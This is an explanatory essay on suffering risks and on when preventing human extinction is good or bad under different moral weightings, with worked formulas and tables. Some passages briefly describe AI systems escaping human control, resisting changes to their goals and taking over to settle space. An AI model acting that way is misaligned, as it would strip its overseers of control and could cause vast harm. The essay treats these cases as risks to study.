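# Preventing worst-case futures as a priority shared by rival moral views

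## Astronomical suffering, extinction and the argument in outline

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk that future events will cause suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Researchers who study the long-term future more often worry about human extinction, but some of them argue that people with quite different moral views should all put more effort into preventing s-risks.

Three possible futures illustrate the subject. In the first, humanity dies out within the next century and no AI systems or other successors outlive it. Wild animals carry on for as long as Earth can support them, and the rest of the galaxy stays as empty as it looks now. In the second, people or their descendants settle other planets, end disease and poverty, and go on living happy lives for millions of years. In the third, a civilisation spreads just as far but depends on the work of digital minds, meaning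 computer programs that can feel, if such programs are possible. Many of these minds suffer severely and cannot complain, and their owners, who may be very content, have little reason to look into it.

Most discussion of the far future compares extinction with a happy civilisation. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor objected to this comparison in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly on s-risks. They pointed out that survival does not guarantee a good future, and that futures in which humans die out can differ enormously in how much suffering they contain.

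### What counts as an s-risk

Althaus and Gloor define s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". By "significant" they mean large relative to expected future suffering, which is the average across all the ways the future could go, weighted by likelihood. They leave out suffering that nobody could affect, such as that of creatures too far away to reach.

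*S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) gives an older wording alongside the newer one. The older wording sets an absolute bar of suffering that "vastly exceeds all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The two wordings can classify a large and happy future differently. Suppose 10^35 people live good lives and each of them has one bad headache. That makes roughly 10^24 headaches for every human being ever born, so the total almost certainly exceeds all human suffering to date. The older wording may therefore count this near-utopia as an s-risk. Under the newer wording, the headaches matter only if they make up a sizeable part of expected future suffering, which they do not if there is a realistic chance of futures full of torment.

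Althaus and Gloor give the example of a future that already contains 10^35 happy individuals and an event that adds 10^25 unhappy ones. The happy outnumber the unhappy by ten billion to one, but 10^25 is still more than a quadrillion times the number of people alive today, and they class the event as an s-risk. It is not an existential catastrophe, because humanity keeps nearly all of its potential for good. At most, as they concede in a note, one could say that the future would have been even better if the added beings had been happy too.

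The example depends on the unstated assumption that futures with far more suffering are very unlikely. If there were even a 1% chance of a future with 10^35 beings in misery, the expected number of unhappy beings would be 10^33. The 10^25 in the example is only a hundred-millionth of that, so the event would be too small to qualify under the relative definition.

### Extinction risk and existential risk

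Extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out, whatever happens afterwards. If a pandemic killed everyone, there might be no intelligent life left on Earth. If an AI system killed everyone, the system would still be there, and it might settle space and create minds of its own. In the Center on Long-Term Risk talk *S-risks* (2017), Max Daniel illustrated how this could go wrong with the stock example of a powerful AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such a system might simulate feeling beings to learn more about paperclip production, or create "worker" programs that learn through pain, much as people learn not to touch a hot plate. But the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial standpoint, provided the newcomers share the intelligence and sentience that make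 humans special.

Existential risk is a wider class than extinction risk. In *Existential Risk* (2013), Nick Bostrom defines it as a threat either to end Earth-originating intelligent life too early or to destroy, permanently and drastically, its potential for a desirable future. Greaves gives examples that involve no extinction: a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to rule the world permanently, or a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation.

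Because "potential" is partly a word about value, writers disagree on whether every s-risk is also an existential risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats s-risks as a special class of existential risk. Daniel did the same, with an exception. Suppose suffering fills a quarter of the universe and happiness fills the other three quarters. Someone who thinks that the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard this as humanity reaching its full potential, and for that person it is an s-risk and not an existential one. Baumann also describes the opposite reading, on which only a future free of severe suffering fulfils humanity's potential, so that every s-risk is an existential risk by definition. If one allows, as Althaus and Gloor do, that the two can come apart, all four combinations are possible, and Baumann offers a case of each:

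| | S-risk | Not an s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential risk** | AI that escapes human control | An empty universe |
| **Not an existential risk** | Suffering subroutines (parts of a useful computer system that can suffer) | A utopian future |

### How astronomical suffering could come about

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) provides the usual classification, which sorts s-risks by cause. An incidental s-risk arises when an efficient way of reaching some goal happens to create a great deal of suffering. Those responsible don't intend the suffering. They are either indifferent to it or would prefer a painless method, but not enough to give up efficiency. The civilisation that runs on suffering digital workers is an example. Baumann's precedent is factory farming, where the cheapest way to produce meat entails miserable conditions for animals. Baumann does not count today's factory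 farming as an s-risk, because an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude.

Agential s-risks involve intent. A dictator who enjoys cruelty, and who gains lasting control of very advanced technology, would pose one.

Suffering can also occur without a powerful agent causing it, and Baumann calls such cases natural s-risks. Wild animals on Earth face hunger, disease and predators, and if the same were true on a great many planets, the total suffering could be astronomical. If humans carried wildlife to those planets, for instance while making them habitable, the resulting s-risk would be incidental rather than natural, because the label depends on the cause, not the victims. Baumann finds natural s-risks less worrying than the other kinds, partly because nobody has observed life beyond Earth.

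### Weighing suffering against happiness

People who agree on every fact about a future can still disagree about whether it is worth having. One way to state the disagreement is with a suffering weight, *w*, which is the number of units of happiness a view requires to make up for one unit of equally intense suffering. Althaus and Gloor call it the normative exchange rate.

Daniel's divided universe shows how the value of a future depends on the weight *w* given to suffering. Suppose it contains three units of happiness for each unit of suffering. With *w* = 1 its value is 3 − 1 = 2, so it is better than nothing. With *w* = 10 its value is 3 − 10 = −7, so an empty universe would be preferable. The verdict changes at *w* = 3, the threshold weight in this case.

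A suffering-focused view gives preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes two main forms. The first holds that a large enough amount of good can make up for suffering, so *w* is high but finite. The second holds that no amount of happiness can make up for some kinds of suffering, so no finite *w* describes it. Classical utilitarians count happiness and suffering equally.

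What a person should work on depends on the facts as well as on *w*. In practice, given our estimates of the facts, an upside-focused view recommends securing very good futures, and a downside-focused view recommends preventing very bad ones. A classical utilitarian who expects far more happiness than suffering in the future is upside-focused. If new evidence convinced them that the future would be mostly miserable and that little could be done to make it happy, they would become downside-focused without changing their moral theory. A downside-focused view doesn't have to be about suffering, since someone might care most about preventing violations of rights.

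Many people are unsure which of these views is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, as distinct from uncertainty about facts, such as how many beings will exist in a thousand years. Althaus and Gloor adopt one proposal for acting under moral uncertainty, which is to imagine a parliament where each moral view has votes according to how plausible one finds it. They think suffering reduction should get many votes.

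### Where the idea came from

In the founding essay, *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Brian Tomasik asked whether space colonisation would raise or lower total suffering, without counting happiness, and put the probability that it would raise the total at about 70%. Later writers usually date the essay to 2013, the year of its last major update. Althaus and Gloor say that Tomasik essentially coined the term "suffering risk".

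Tomasik cared mainly about reducing suffering but did not recommend trying to stop space colonisation, because someone would probably go ahead anyway and a hostile campaign would turn people against the cause of reducing suffering. Tomasik instead proposed a bargain in which enthusiasts could spread into space in return for stronger safeguards against suffering there. Tomasik also remarked in the essay that everyone cares about preventing future suffering, a point that became more important later.

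Althaus and Gloor made that common ground central in 2016. They addressed people of many moral outlooks, including those for whom suffering is one strong concern among several, and appealed to moral uncertainty and cooperation. In 2018, Gloor worked out what upside-focused and downside-focused views each imply and looked for projects that both would support. DiGiovanni summarized the case as three claims in a 2023 guide. The first, known as longtermism, is that people ought to focus on influencing the long-term future and can do so for the better. The second is that reducing intense suffering is among the top priorities in that effort. The third is that the most effective way to reduce it is to aim at avoiding the worst plausible outcomes.

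### The argument

Put together, these writings yield an argument with five premises.

1. *Nearly every moral view counts preventing astronomical suffering as an improvement.* Baumann calls a future without such suffering a "common denominator of almost all (plausible) value systems". The premise includes the usual condition that other things are equal, and it allows people to disagree about how large the improvement is.

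2. *The value of preventing extinction changes sign with the suffering weight.* Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets. A few tickets win a utopia, others win a mixture of happiness and serious suffering, and some bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. The more one cares about suffering compared with happiness, the less attractive the lottery becomes, and for someone whose *w* is high enough it is better not to play.

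3. *Under moral uncertainty, options that are good on all credible views deserve extra priority.* Such options are sign-robust, meaning better than doing nothing on every moral view under consideration, whatever the size of the benefit. According to DiGiovanni, several approaches to moral uncertainty can favour an option of this sort even when it is not the best one by the lights of the view a person finds most likely.

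4. *Much expected suffering lies in the worst outcomes, and people alive now can influence these.* DiGiovanni's version is a comparison: steering from the worst outcomes towards a middling future would prevent many times more suffering than steering from a middling future towards one with no suffering at all. Influence is possible because some events lead to lock-in, a state of the world that then persists for a very long time. The main candidate is the arrival of an AI system powerful enough to defeat its rivals and to stop humans from changing its goals.

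5. *The work is neglected*, so that some of the best opportunities are probably still open.

Therefore resources should shift towards worst-case work, that is, work aimed at making the futures with most suffering less likely or less bad.

The last two premises are needed because, on almost any values, the worst risk is not automatically the best one to work on. It can have the most victims and the worst suffering, and still be too improbable to bother with, impossible to reduce, or already handled by plenty of capable people. Without these premises, the argument would take a shortcut that Daniel warned against in 2017: the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, s-risks are the worst risks, and so preventing s-risks is the best thing to do.

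The argument also needs moral premises, because a classical utilitarian could accept everything about lock-in and neglect and still put all available money into preventing extinction, believing that the value of a flourishing future would outweigh the suffering. Under the argument, this person should take seriously the chance that *w* is much higher than 1. If it is, preventing extinction may do harm, but preventing astronomical suffering is an improvement whatever *w* is.

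The conclusion is about changing the present division of effort, and it does not require anyone to stop working on preventing extinction. Althaus and Gloor urge people with suffering-focused values to cooperate closely with those who do that work.

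## When preventing extinction is good and when it is bad

Suppose that a project lowers the probability of human extinction by an amount *d*. If humanity survives, the future will contain some happiness and some suffering. Let *G* and *B* be the expected amounts of each, that is, the averages over everything that could happen after survival. Suppose also, for the moment, that extinction leaves an empty universe with neither happiness nor suffering in it. Someone with suffering weight *w* then values survival at *G* − *wB*, and the project buys an extra chance *d* of getting it, so the project is worth

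*d*(*G* − *wB*).

Preventing extinction has positive value if *w* is below the threshold weight *G*/*B* and negative value if *w* is above it. The lottery comparison in Althaus and Gloor's Center on Long-Term Risk essay is based on this rule.

Take *G* = 100, *B* = 1 and a project that cuts the risk by one percentage point, so that *d* = 0.01. For a classical utilitarian, with *w* = 1, the project is worth 0.01 × (100 − 1) = 0.99. With *w* = 100 it is worth 0, and with *w* = 1,000 it is worth 0.01 × (100 − 1,000) = −9. The size of *d* never affects the sign, so for someone with *w* = 1,000, a more successful project does more harm. For someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, there is no threshold to calculate, because any extreme suffering in *B* makes survival a bad bet, as long as the alternative is an empty universe.

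### How much happiness for each unit of suffering

Published guesses about *G*/*B* vary very widely. Althaus calls the weight a person gives to suffering the N-ratio, and the expected ratio of happiness to suffering the E-ratio. The terms came up in *AMA Tobias Baumann Center for Reducing Suffering*, an online question-and-answer session, as a way to separate moral disagreements from factual ones. People who disagree about preventing extinction may differ on either ratio or both.

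The most optimistic figure is a million to one. Althaus and Gloor heard it in private from prominent members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. If it were right, the moral disagreement would hardly matter. With *G* = 1,000,000 and *B* = 1, even someone with *w* = 1,000 would value survival at 999,000. Althaus and Gloor reject the figure because they doubt that anyone has enough evidence for such a lopsided forecast, given how much about the far future nobody has thought of. They do agree that the future probably holds more happiness than suffering, perhaps a good deal more, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally.

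A little doubt can greatly lower the expected ratio of happiness to suffering. Suppose someone is 99% sure of the million-to-one forecast and gives a 1% chance to an even split, with 500,000 units each of happiness and suffering. Expected happiness falls slightly, to 995,000, but expected suffering rises from 1 to about 5,000, so the ratio drops from a million to about 200.

Gloor's 2018 analysis estimates that a view becomes downside-focused if it makes reducing extreme suffering about 100 times, or maybe 1,000 times, as important as creating the best possible happiness. In a discussion of the analysis, Gloor said that 100 was a best guess and that 1,000 added a margin of caution. The estimate marks the point where preventing bad futures becomes the better use of effort, which depends on how easy each kind of work is, so it is not quite an estimate of *G*/*B*. Someone with a weight below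 *G*/*B* could be glad that humanity survives and still do more good by preventing suffering. The estimate is also one person's rough judgement about states of mind that no one has experienced. As Gloor says, happiness and suffering have no "proper units", so a weight of 100 means little until one specifies which happiness and which suffering to compare.

In the same analysis, Gloor guesses that if humans or their successors colonise space, a near-ideal outcome is about 40 times less likely than an outcome with much less happiness. (Gloor would raise the chance of something like utopia to perhaps 10% if, for instance, many countries outlawed factory farming within a few decades.) Yet Gloor also thinks that classical utilitarians are right to expect good things from the future. The two opinions are compatible because the best futures could contain so much happiness. Suppose that one surviving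 civilisation in 41 produces 4,100 units of happiness and no suffering, while each of the other 40 produces no happiness and slightly more than one unit of suffering. Then *G* = 100 and *B* = 1, as in the first example. A classical utilitarian should strongly want humanity to survive, even though survival turns out badly 40 times out of 41.

### If someone else takes our place

The universe may not stay empty after humans are gone. Aliens might arrive, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or the cause of extinction might itself be an AI system that goes on to settle space. Let *r* be the probability that others end up using the resources that our descendants would have used, and let *G*′ and *B*′ be the happiness and suffering they would produce. Preventing extinction now does two things: it brings about *G* and *B*, and it prevents, on average, *rG*′ and *rB*′. Its value becomes

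*d*[(*G* − *rG*′) − *w*(*B* − *rB*′)].

The table keeps *G* = 100 and *B* = 1 and varies the successors.

| After human extinction | *r* | *G*′ | *B*′ | Value of prevention, divided by *d* | Prevention is bad when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | 0 | – | – | 100 − *w* | *w* is above 100 |
| Successors cause somewhat more suffering | 0.5 | 20 | 1.5 | 90 − 0.25*w* | *w* is above 360 |
| Successors cause much more suffering | 0.5 | 20 | 4 | 90 + *w* | never |
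| Successors are happier than we would be | 0.9 | 120 | 1 | −8 − 0.1*w* | always |

The third row has no threshold. The successors would produce 20 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, but have only an even chance of appearing, so human extinction leads on average to 10 units of happiness and 2 of suffering. Human survival leads to 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, which is better on both counts. Someone with a very high *w* has even more reason to prevent extinction than a classical utilitarian, because they care more about the unit of suffering that survival avoids.

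For this to happen, *rB*′ has to be larger than *B*. DiGiovanni set out this condition in a 2021 critique of the case for preventing extinction. If one cares only about suffering, the successors must be worse than humans by a factor of more than 1/*r*, so they must cause more than twice as much suffering if there is an even chance of successors, and more than ten times as much if there is a 10% chance. DiGiovanni considers this slightly too lenient, because successors would start later and could reach less of the universe. Another species on Earth would need millions of years to reach our level of technology, and aliens might need billions.

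Most people have no idea whether aliens would treat other minds better or worse than humans would. If we therefore assume they would be about the same on average, then *G*′ = *G* and *B*′ = *B*, and the formula simplifies to *d*(1 − *r*)(*G* − *wB*). The threshold is again *G*/*B*, as in the empty universe, but preventing extinction does less good or harm. With *r* = 0.7, it does only 30% as much as the simple formula implies.

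The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* builds on the same uncertainty. Most writing on s-risks is about how much suffering human civilisation might cause. But humans might also prevent suffering, chiefly by occupying space that a crueller civilisation would otherwise have taken. A graph of our possible effects on total suffering therefore has two tails, one for the worst suffering we might cause and the other for the worst we might prevent. In the Center's simple model, if *N* civilisations cause a total amount *S* of suffering, and we know nothing special about ours, we should expect it to cause *S*/*N*. Our actual effect could be far from this average. By analogy, a randomly chosen person probably adds to animal suffering by eating meat, but some people reduce it through advocacy, and a few cause far more than their share. The Center thinks the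 two tails are probably unequal, with more suffering caused than prevented.

The size of the second tail depends on how crowded the universe will be. The Center quotes an estimate by Lukas Finnveden that rests on the self-indication assumption, the disputed principle that our own existence is evidence that the universe has many observers. On that assumption, others will already have colonised 95% of the reachable universe before anyone from Earth arrives. Other civilisations would eventually reach about 70% of the remainder too, leaving only 1.5% of the reachable universe empty without us. If this is right, *r* is about 0.7 for the space that we could take, and aliens would need to cause over 1.4 times as much suffering as humans before someone concerned only with suffering should prefer human survival. In that case, the Center suggests, the quality of whichever civilisation colonises space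 matters most, and better human values and more cooperation would help with both tails.

The extended formula also shows how preventing extinction by pandemic differs from preventing extinction by an AI system that outlives us. Suppose that *r* is 0.1 after a pandemic and 0.95 after an AI takeover, and that in both cases the successors would produce 20 units of happiness and 4 of suffering. Preventing the pandemic is worth 98 − 0.6*w* per unit of *d*, which is negative for anyone whose *w* is above about 163. Preventing the takeover is worth 81 + 2.8*w*, which is positive for everyone. This result depends on the assumption that the AI would cause more suffering than we would. DiGiovanni suspects, very tentatively, that AI systems with goals unrelated to ours would cause slightly less. In that case, preventing a takeover would also be negative for anyone whose *w* is high enough, although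 work on AI alignment affects suffering in other ways besides preventing takeover.

People who care mostly about happiness can also conclude that preventing human extinction is bad if they expect successors to replace us. In the last row of the table, it is bad at every suffering weight, including *w* = 1, because the successors are expected to be happier than we would have been. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks (2026) warns that some utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

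### The case that survival is good in expectation

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz make the fullest case for preventing extinction on these terms in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They judge outcomes by the total welfare of everyone in them and count creating a happy being as good. They also assume that humanity will settle space if it survives, since nearly all the expected beings would live there.

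Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine today's world on a larger scale, but this doesn't settle whether the future would be good. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but most farmed animals probably do not have lives worth living, since 93% of them are on factory farms. Wild animals vastly outnumber both groups. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a model to combine these effects. When they weighted each being by its number of neurons, the future came out good because happy people dominated the total. When they used the square root of the number of neurons, it came out bad because suffering wild animals dominated instead. Taking square roots gives small brains much more weight, so an animal with a millionth of a person's neurons counts for a thousandth of a person instead of a millionth. Nobody knows which weighting is right, or whether neurons are the right thing to count.

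They put more trust in a second argument, about what future agents will want. People with very advanced technology will be able to reshape the world to suit their preferences. Some of those preferences will concern others, and these will probably either overlap with what we would value after careful reflection or involve things we are indifferent to. Future agents are much less likely to deliberately pursue what we consider bad. Many people want others to be happy, but hardly anyone wants others to be miserable for its own sake. If powerful agents pursue good things on purpose and cause bad things mostly by accident, the good should tend to outweigh the bad.

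Brauner and Grosse-Holz then drop the assumption that the universe would stay empty without us. They think that colonisation by aliens, another species or an uncontrolled AI may well be worse than colonisation by our descendants. They add that the universe may already contain suffering that humans could one day relieve. Both points count in favour of survival, most of all for people with a high *w*.

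Their last argument is that a project to prevent extinction by pandemic or nuclear war will also prevent many smaller catastrophes, from which civilisation would recover, perhaps with crueller values or fiercer rivalries. This argument is central to Siebe Rozendal's *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future* (2019). Rozendal writes that reducing the sources of extinction risk could be good even if the future is worse than extinction, provided that most catastrophes don't kill everyone.

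Preventing catastrophes can be good even by the values of someone who thinks extinction would be better than survival. Gloor guesses that a large catastrophe involving disease or nuclear weapons would, with a probability of roughly 80–90%, only delay the colonisation of space. Suppose the probability is 90%, and consider again someone with *w* = 1,000, for whom our survival is worth 100 − 1,000 = −900 compared with an empty universe. Suppose also that a civilisation which recovers from a catastrophe produces as much happiness as ours would have, but 20% more suffering. Of ten catastrophes prevented, one would have ended in extinction, and preventing it is a loss of 900 by this person's values. The other nine would have led to recovery, and preventing each of them is a gain of 200, or 1,800 in total. On average, prevention is therefore worth +90 per catastrophe. It would break even if the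 recovered civilisation produced 10% more suffering than ours.

It is very uncertain whether recovery would make things that much worse. Gloor thinks it more likely than not would make them worse, but tentatively concludes that the harm from more space colonisation is larger. DiGiovanni adds that many people who work on extinction deliberately choose the risks most likely to kill everyone, which are not the ones where this side effect is greatest. If the work is good because it promotes global stability, it may be better to promote stability directly.

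Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that, overall, efforts to reduce extinction risk look good in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences. The value ranges from close to zero to enormous, depending on the view.

### DiGiovanni's reply

DiGiovanni's critique attacks both the moral and the factual premises. The moral objection concerns the practice of adding up happiness and suffering on a single scale. Anyone who does this has to accept what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Compare two worlds:

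- In the first, a billion people have wonderful lives, worth 100 units each, and nobody suffers at all. The total is 10^11.
- In the second, ten billion people have lives of pure suffering, worth −100 units each, which makes −10^12. There are also two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit each, which makes +2 × 10^12. The total is +10^12.

The second world has ten times the total value of the first, so the adding-up view ranks it higher. DiGiovanni does not find this ranking credible and proposes a principle that rules it out. Under this principle, a world where everyone is extremely well off and nobody suffers is never worse than a world that contains vast numbers of utterly miserable beings, whoever else lives there.

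Giving suffering a higher finite weight does not solve the problem, because it only raises the number of barely happy people needed to outweigh the misery. With *w* = 1,000, the misery counts for −10^15, but two quadrillion such people still outweigh it. DiGiovanni takes this as a reason to consider views on which no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. On such views, the expected ratio of happiness to suffering does not matter, because the average future almost certainly includes some terrible lives.

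But the stronger views also have implications that are hard to accept. If a single terrible experience outweighs any amount of happiness, then a mediocre world with no such experience is better than a near-utopia with a tiny chance of one. DiGiovanni acknowledges this and replies that views on which enough happiness can outweigh any suffering face a similar problem with tiny probabilities of enormous happiness. Arrhenius proved that every theory of population ethics must violate at least one of five principles, each of which is very hard to deny. DiGiovanni concludes only that people should be seriously uncertain between the rival views, and that those who currently give little weight to suffering-focused views should give them more.

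The factual objections would worry even a classical utilitarian. Many writers on the long-term future think that value is complex and requires things like friendship, knowledge and freedom together, whereas suffering seems simple. DiGiovanni borrows a comparison from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, in which a world of nothing but intense mindless pleasure may be good but is surely not very good, while a world of nothing but intense pain is terrible. If good futures need many ingredients and bad ones need only pain, a future that nobody guides carefully is more likely to be bad. This lowers *G* without lowering *B*, which lowers the threshold weight.

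The track record of moral progress is not very reassuring either. Someone who predicted in 1921 that kinder attitudes would limit the growth of human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong, because of factory farming. DiGiovanni fears that digital minds will get even less sympathy than animals do.

For someone focused on suffering, one of the best reasons to want humanity to survive is that only humans might one day help wild animals. But DiGiovanni supposes a 0.0001% chance, or one in a million, that humans will spread wildlife, real or simulated, on the scale of a million Earths. The expected result is one extra Earth's worth of wild animals, which matches the most humans could achieve by ending all wild-animal suffering on Earth. At any higher probability the expected harm is greater, so even a remote chance of harm can outweigh the possible good when the harm would be a million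 times larger.

The two sides also disagree about how often future agents would try to help or to hurt. To estimate how much existing suffering humans might relieve in space, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on harmful ones. DiGiovanni accepts every other step of the estimate but thinks the ratio should be 10 to 1 at most, partly because well-meaning people may want to spread life, and suffering along with it. With that change alone, the expected harm exceeds the expected relief.

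DiGiovanni claims that the value of preventing extinction is not *robustly* positive, so people who want to improve the long-term future may do better to work on something else. DiGiovanni does not claim to have shown that human survival would be bad.

### Can anyone know the sign?

According to an essay from the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies the expansion of moral concern, preventing extinction is a top priority only if survival and interstellar colonisation have a *highly* positive expected value. More recently, researchers have asked whether anyone can justifiably claim that they do.

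Jim Buhler (2025), in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, argues that nobody can determine by argument alone whether preventing extinction is good. We also have to weigh guesses about aliens, future values and considerations nobody has discovered yet, and two experts who know all the arguments could still disagree because their intuitions differ. In the replacement formula, a small difference between their guesses can reverse the verdict. With *r* = 0.5 and *G*′ = 20, suppose that one expert thinks alien successors would produce 1.9 units of suffering and the other thinks 2.1. For someone with *w* = 2,000, preventing human extinction is worth −10 per unit of *d* on the first guess and +190 on the second.

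Buhler then offers a reason to distrust intuitions that favour survival. Evolution may have favoured people who were hopeful about the future and wanted many descendants, whether or not their hopes were justified. If so, their optimism is poor evidence. DiGiovanni had made a similar point about why people think happiness can make up for suffering. Buhler stresses that the argument supports agnosticism at most, not pessimism.

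In the discussion below the essay, Cody Fenwick objected that this is only a story, since no one has shown that beliefs about the far future are heritable or that natural selection acted on them, and it is easy to invent evolutionary stories for the opposite beliefs. Fenwick also pointed out that many people see nothing especially good about creating extra happy lives, which is hard to explain if evolution pushed everyone towards wanting more people. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objected more generally that if relying on judgement calls makes a belief unjustified, then we can't justifiably believe even that the external world exists. Fenwick seems right that the evolutionary part needs evidence it doesn't yet have. But Buhler's first point doesn't depend on that part, because the calculation is just as fragile wherever the guesses come from.

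In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Nicholas Kruus (2025) notes that experts' political forecasts are hardly better than chance after five years, and that climate and population models rarely extend beyond about a century. Arguments for preventing extinction, however, often depend on people having good lives for hundreds of millions of years. Kruus argues that if we know nothing about whether the far future will be good or bad, we should treat both as equally likely, so the good and bad possibilities cancel and the far future has an expected value of zero. The value of preventing extinction is then, very roughly, the number of people who would die in the catastrophe multiplied by the reduction in risk. On these assumptions, some global health charities do more good per dollar than efforts to prevent extinction.

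Setting the far future's value to zero out of ignorance is less neutral than it looks, because measuring "good" and "bad" on one scale already presupposes an exchange rate. If the value is zero for a classical utilitarian, then *G* = *B*, and someone who gives the bad twice as much weight (*w* = 2) will value the same future at *G* − 2*B* = −*G*, which may be an astronomically large loss. If the value is instead zero for the second person, then *G* = 2*B*, and the classical utilitarian should consider the future very good. Ignorance about the facts therefore cannot make the value zero for both people at once. Kruus also treats complete ignorance only as plausible, and considers a weaker kind more likely, which would adjust the calculation without eliminating it.

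### Reasons that do not depend on future happiness

People usually want to prevent extinction because everyone would die, not because of the total value of the next billion years. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, written when there were 7.6 billion people, makes this point for readers who see little or no value in creating new happy people. That many premature deaths would be a vast harm to existing people, so even fairly small reductions in the risk could be well worth paying for.

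One can add a term *D* for these deaths inside the brackets of the formula, but it will seldom change the sign for anyone who simply adds everything up. Kruus quotes a main estimate from Greaves and William MacAskill of 10^24 expected future lives, and the eight billion people alive today are less than a hundred-trillionth of that. The value of the future, whether positive or negative, therefore far outweighs *D* unless it is almost exactly zero.

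The deaths of people alive today matter much more to those who don't think morality is only a matter of adding up good and bad. Gloor suggests that ethics may have two parts, caring about everyone's welfare and respecting the people we live among and their goals. The first part could focus on suffering while the second firmly opposes extinction, because nearly everyone wants to live and wants their children to live. Rozendal lists several other traditions that support humanity's survival, at least if the future is significantly good: theories of rights that include justice between generations, social contract theories, and virtue theories.

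As James Fanciullo notes in *Why prevent human extinction?*, several theorists have also recently argued that our reasons to prevent extinction come partly from the value of humanity itself, in addition to the welfare of future people. Others say we owe it to earlier generations to continue the project they handed down to us. DiGiovanni replies that we inherited atrocities as well as achievements, and that a duty to past people could lapse if fulfilling it exposed future people to extreme harm.

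Simon Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, doubts that a species or a civilisation has value of its own. Knutsson would treat an extinction in which everyone dies much like any other mass death. Ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because more people die, and the extinction itself adds no separate loss. Even if humanity does have value of its own, one would have to weigh that value against the suffering individuals would endure if humanity survived.

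Knutsson's main argument relies not on a suffering weight but on the ethics of risk, where it matters who bears a risk, who gains from it and who agreed to it. It may be fine to drive a little too fast to get a badly injured person to hospital, even though this puts pedestrians in slightly more danger, but not just to make a contented passenger happier. Knutsson compares preserving humanity for the sake of future happiness to speeding for the contented passenger. The people who would suffer in a terrible future cannot consent, and they would not be the ones to gain from a happy future, which would contain different people. Knutsson therefore wants to limit extinction prevention, in general, to measures that also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least do not increase it, as preventing great wars would.

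A classical utilitarian will object that this gives no weight to future people who would have had happy lives, and Knutsson does doubt that there is anything bad about their absence. The argument is much weaker for someone who thinks that a happy life benefits the person who lives it.

### Why the doubters do not want extinction

None of the writers who doubt the value of preventing extinction conclude that people who give suffering very high weight should try to cause extinction, and several argue against that conclusion, although it may seem to follow if prevention is bad above some suffering weight.

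Part of the reason is practical. Few catastrophes would kill everyone. In the worked case above, one catastrophe in ten ends in extinction, and the survivors of the rest build a crueller civilisation. *Causing* a catastrophe then has a value of −90 for a person with a suffering weight of 1,000. It kills or injures billions of people and leaves the long-term future worse by that person's standards. DiGiovanni warns that any deliberate attempt to raise extinction risk could have this effect. Such an attempt would also disgrace the cause of reducing suffering, perhaps permanently, and so destroy the best chance of preventing the worst futures.

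Uncertainty is another reason not to cause extinction deliberately. The sign of the formula depends on *w*, *G*, *B* and successors about whom nobody knows anything, and a person could easily be wrong about any of them. Irreversible mass killing is among the worst responses to a calculation that changes sign when a guess about aliens moves from 1.9 to 2.1. DiGiovanni thinks moral uncertainty and common sense both count heavily against it.

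Most moral traditions also distinguish between failing to prevent a harm and causing it. DiGiovanni defends only the first, arguing that someone may spend their career reducing s-risks instead of extinction risk, just as they may choose not to give all their money to the most effective charity. Deliberately increasing extinction risk would violate the rights of everyone alive, and most theories of duty condemn it regardless of how good or bad the future would be.

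Gloor's reason is that people with different aims have to live together. Two altruists might both think that creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering (*w* = 10). One expects 20 units of happiness for each unit of suffering and wants to prevent extinction. The other has read some new arguments, now expects only 5, and no longer wants to. They share values and have talked it over, but they still disagree. If each sabotaged the other's work, both would waste their efforts and neither would get the future they want. Gloor thinks the same holds when the disagreement is about values, because each side has other ways to get much of what it cares about, and downside-focused altruists can look for ways to improve the future that the other side has no reason to oppose.

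## Which moral views want astronomical suffering prevented

The argument's first premise is that, on nearly every moral view, preventing astronomical suffering is an improvement. One can test this by applying each view to the same case. Suppose that ten billion miserable beings will come into existence unless someone acts. Each would have a life at −50 on a scale from −100 (the worst life imaginable) through 0 (neither good nor bad for whoever lives it) to +100 (the best). Someone acts, and the ten billion never exist. Acting requires no sacrifice, breaks no promise and affects no one else. Ten billion is far short of astronomical, but it keeps the arithmetic simple, and most of the verdicts are the same for any larger number.

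Many of the views in the test are population axiologies, which rank outcomes where different numbers of people live. *Population axiology* (Greaves) and *Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2023) survey the main ones.

| View | What makes an outcome better | Is it an improvement to prevent the ten billion lives? |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | More total welfare | Yes |
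| Critical-level views | More welfare, counting each life from a set level such as +10 | Yes, unless the level is −50 or lower |
| Critical-range views | The same, but lives within a certain range make the outcome neither better nor worse | Yes, unless −50 lies in or above the range |
| Prioritarianism | More welfare, with extra weight for the badly off | Yes |
| Negative utilitarianism | Less suffering | Yes |
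| Average utilitarianism | Higher average welfare | Only if everyone else averages above −50 |
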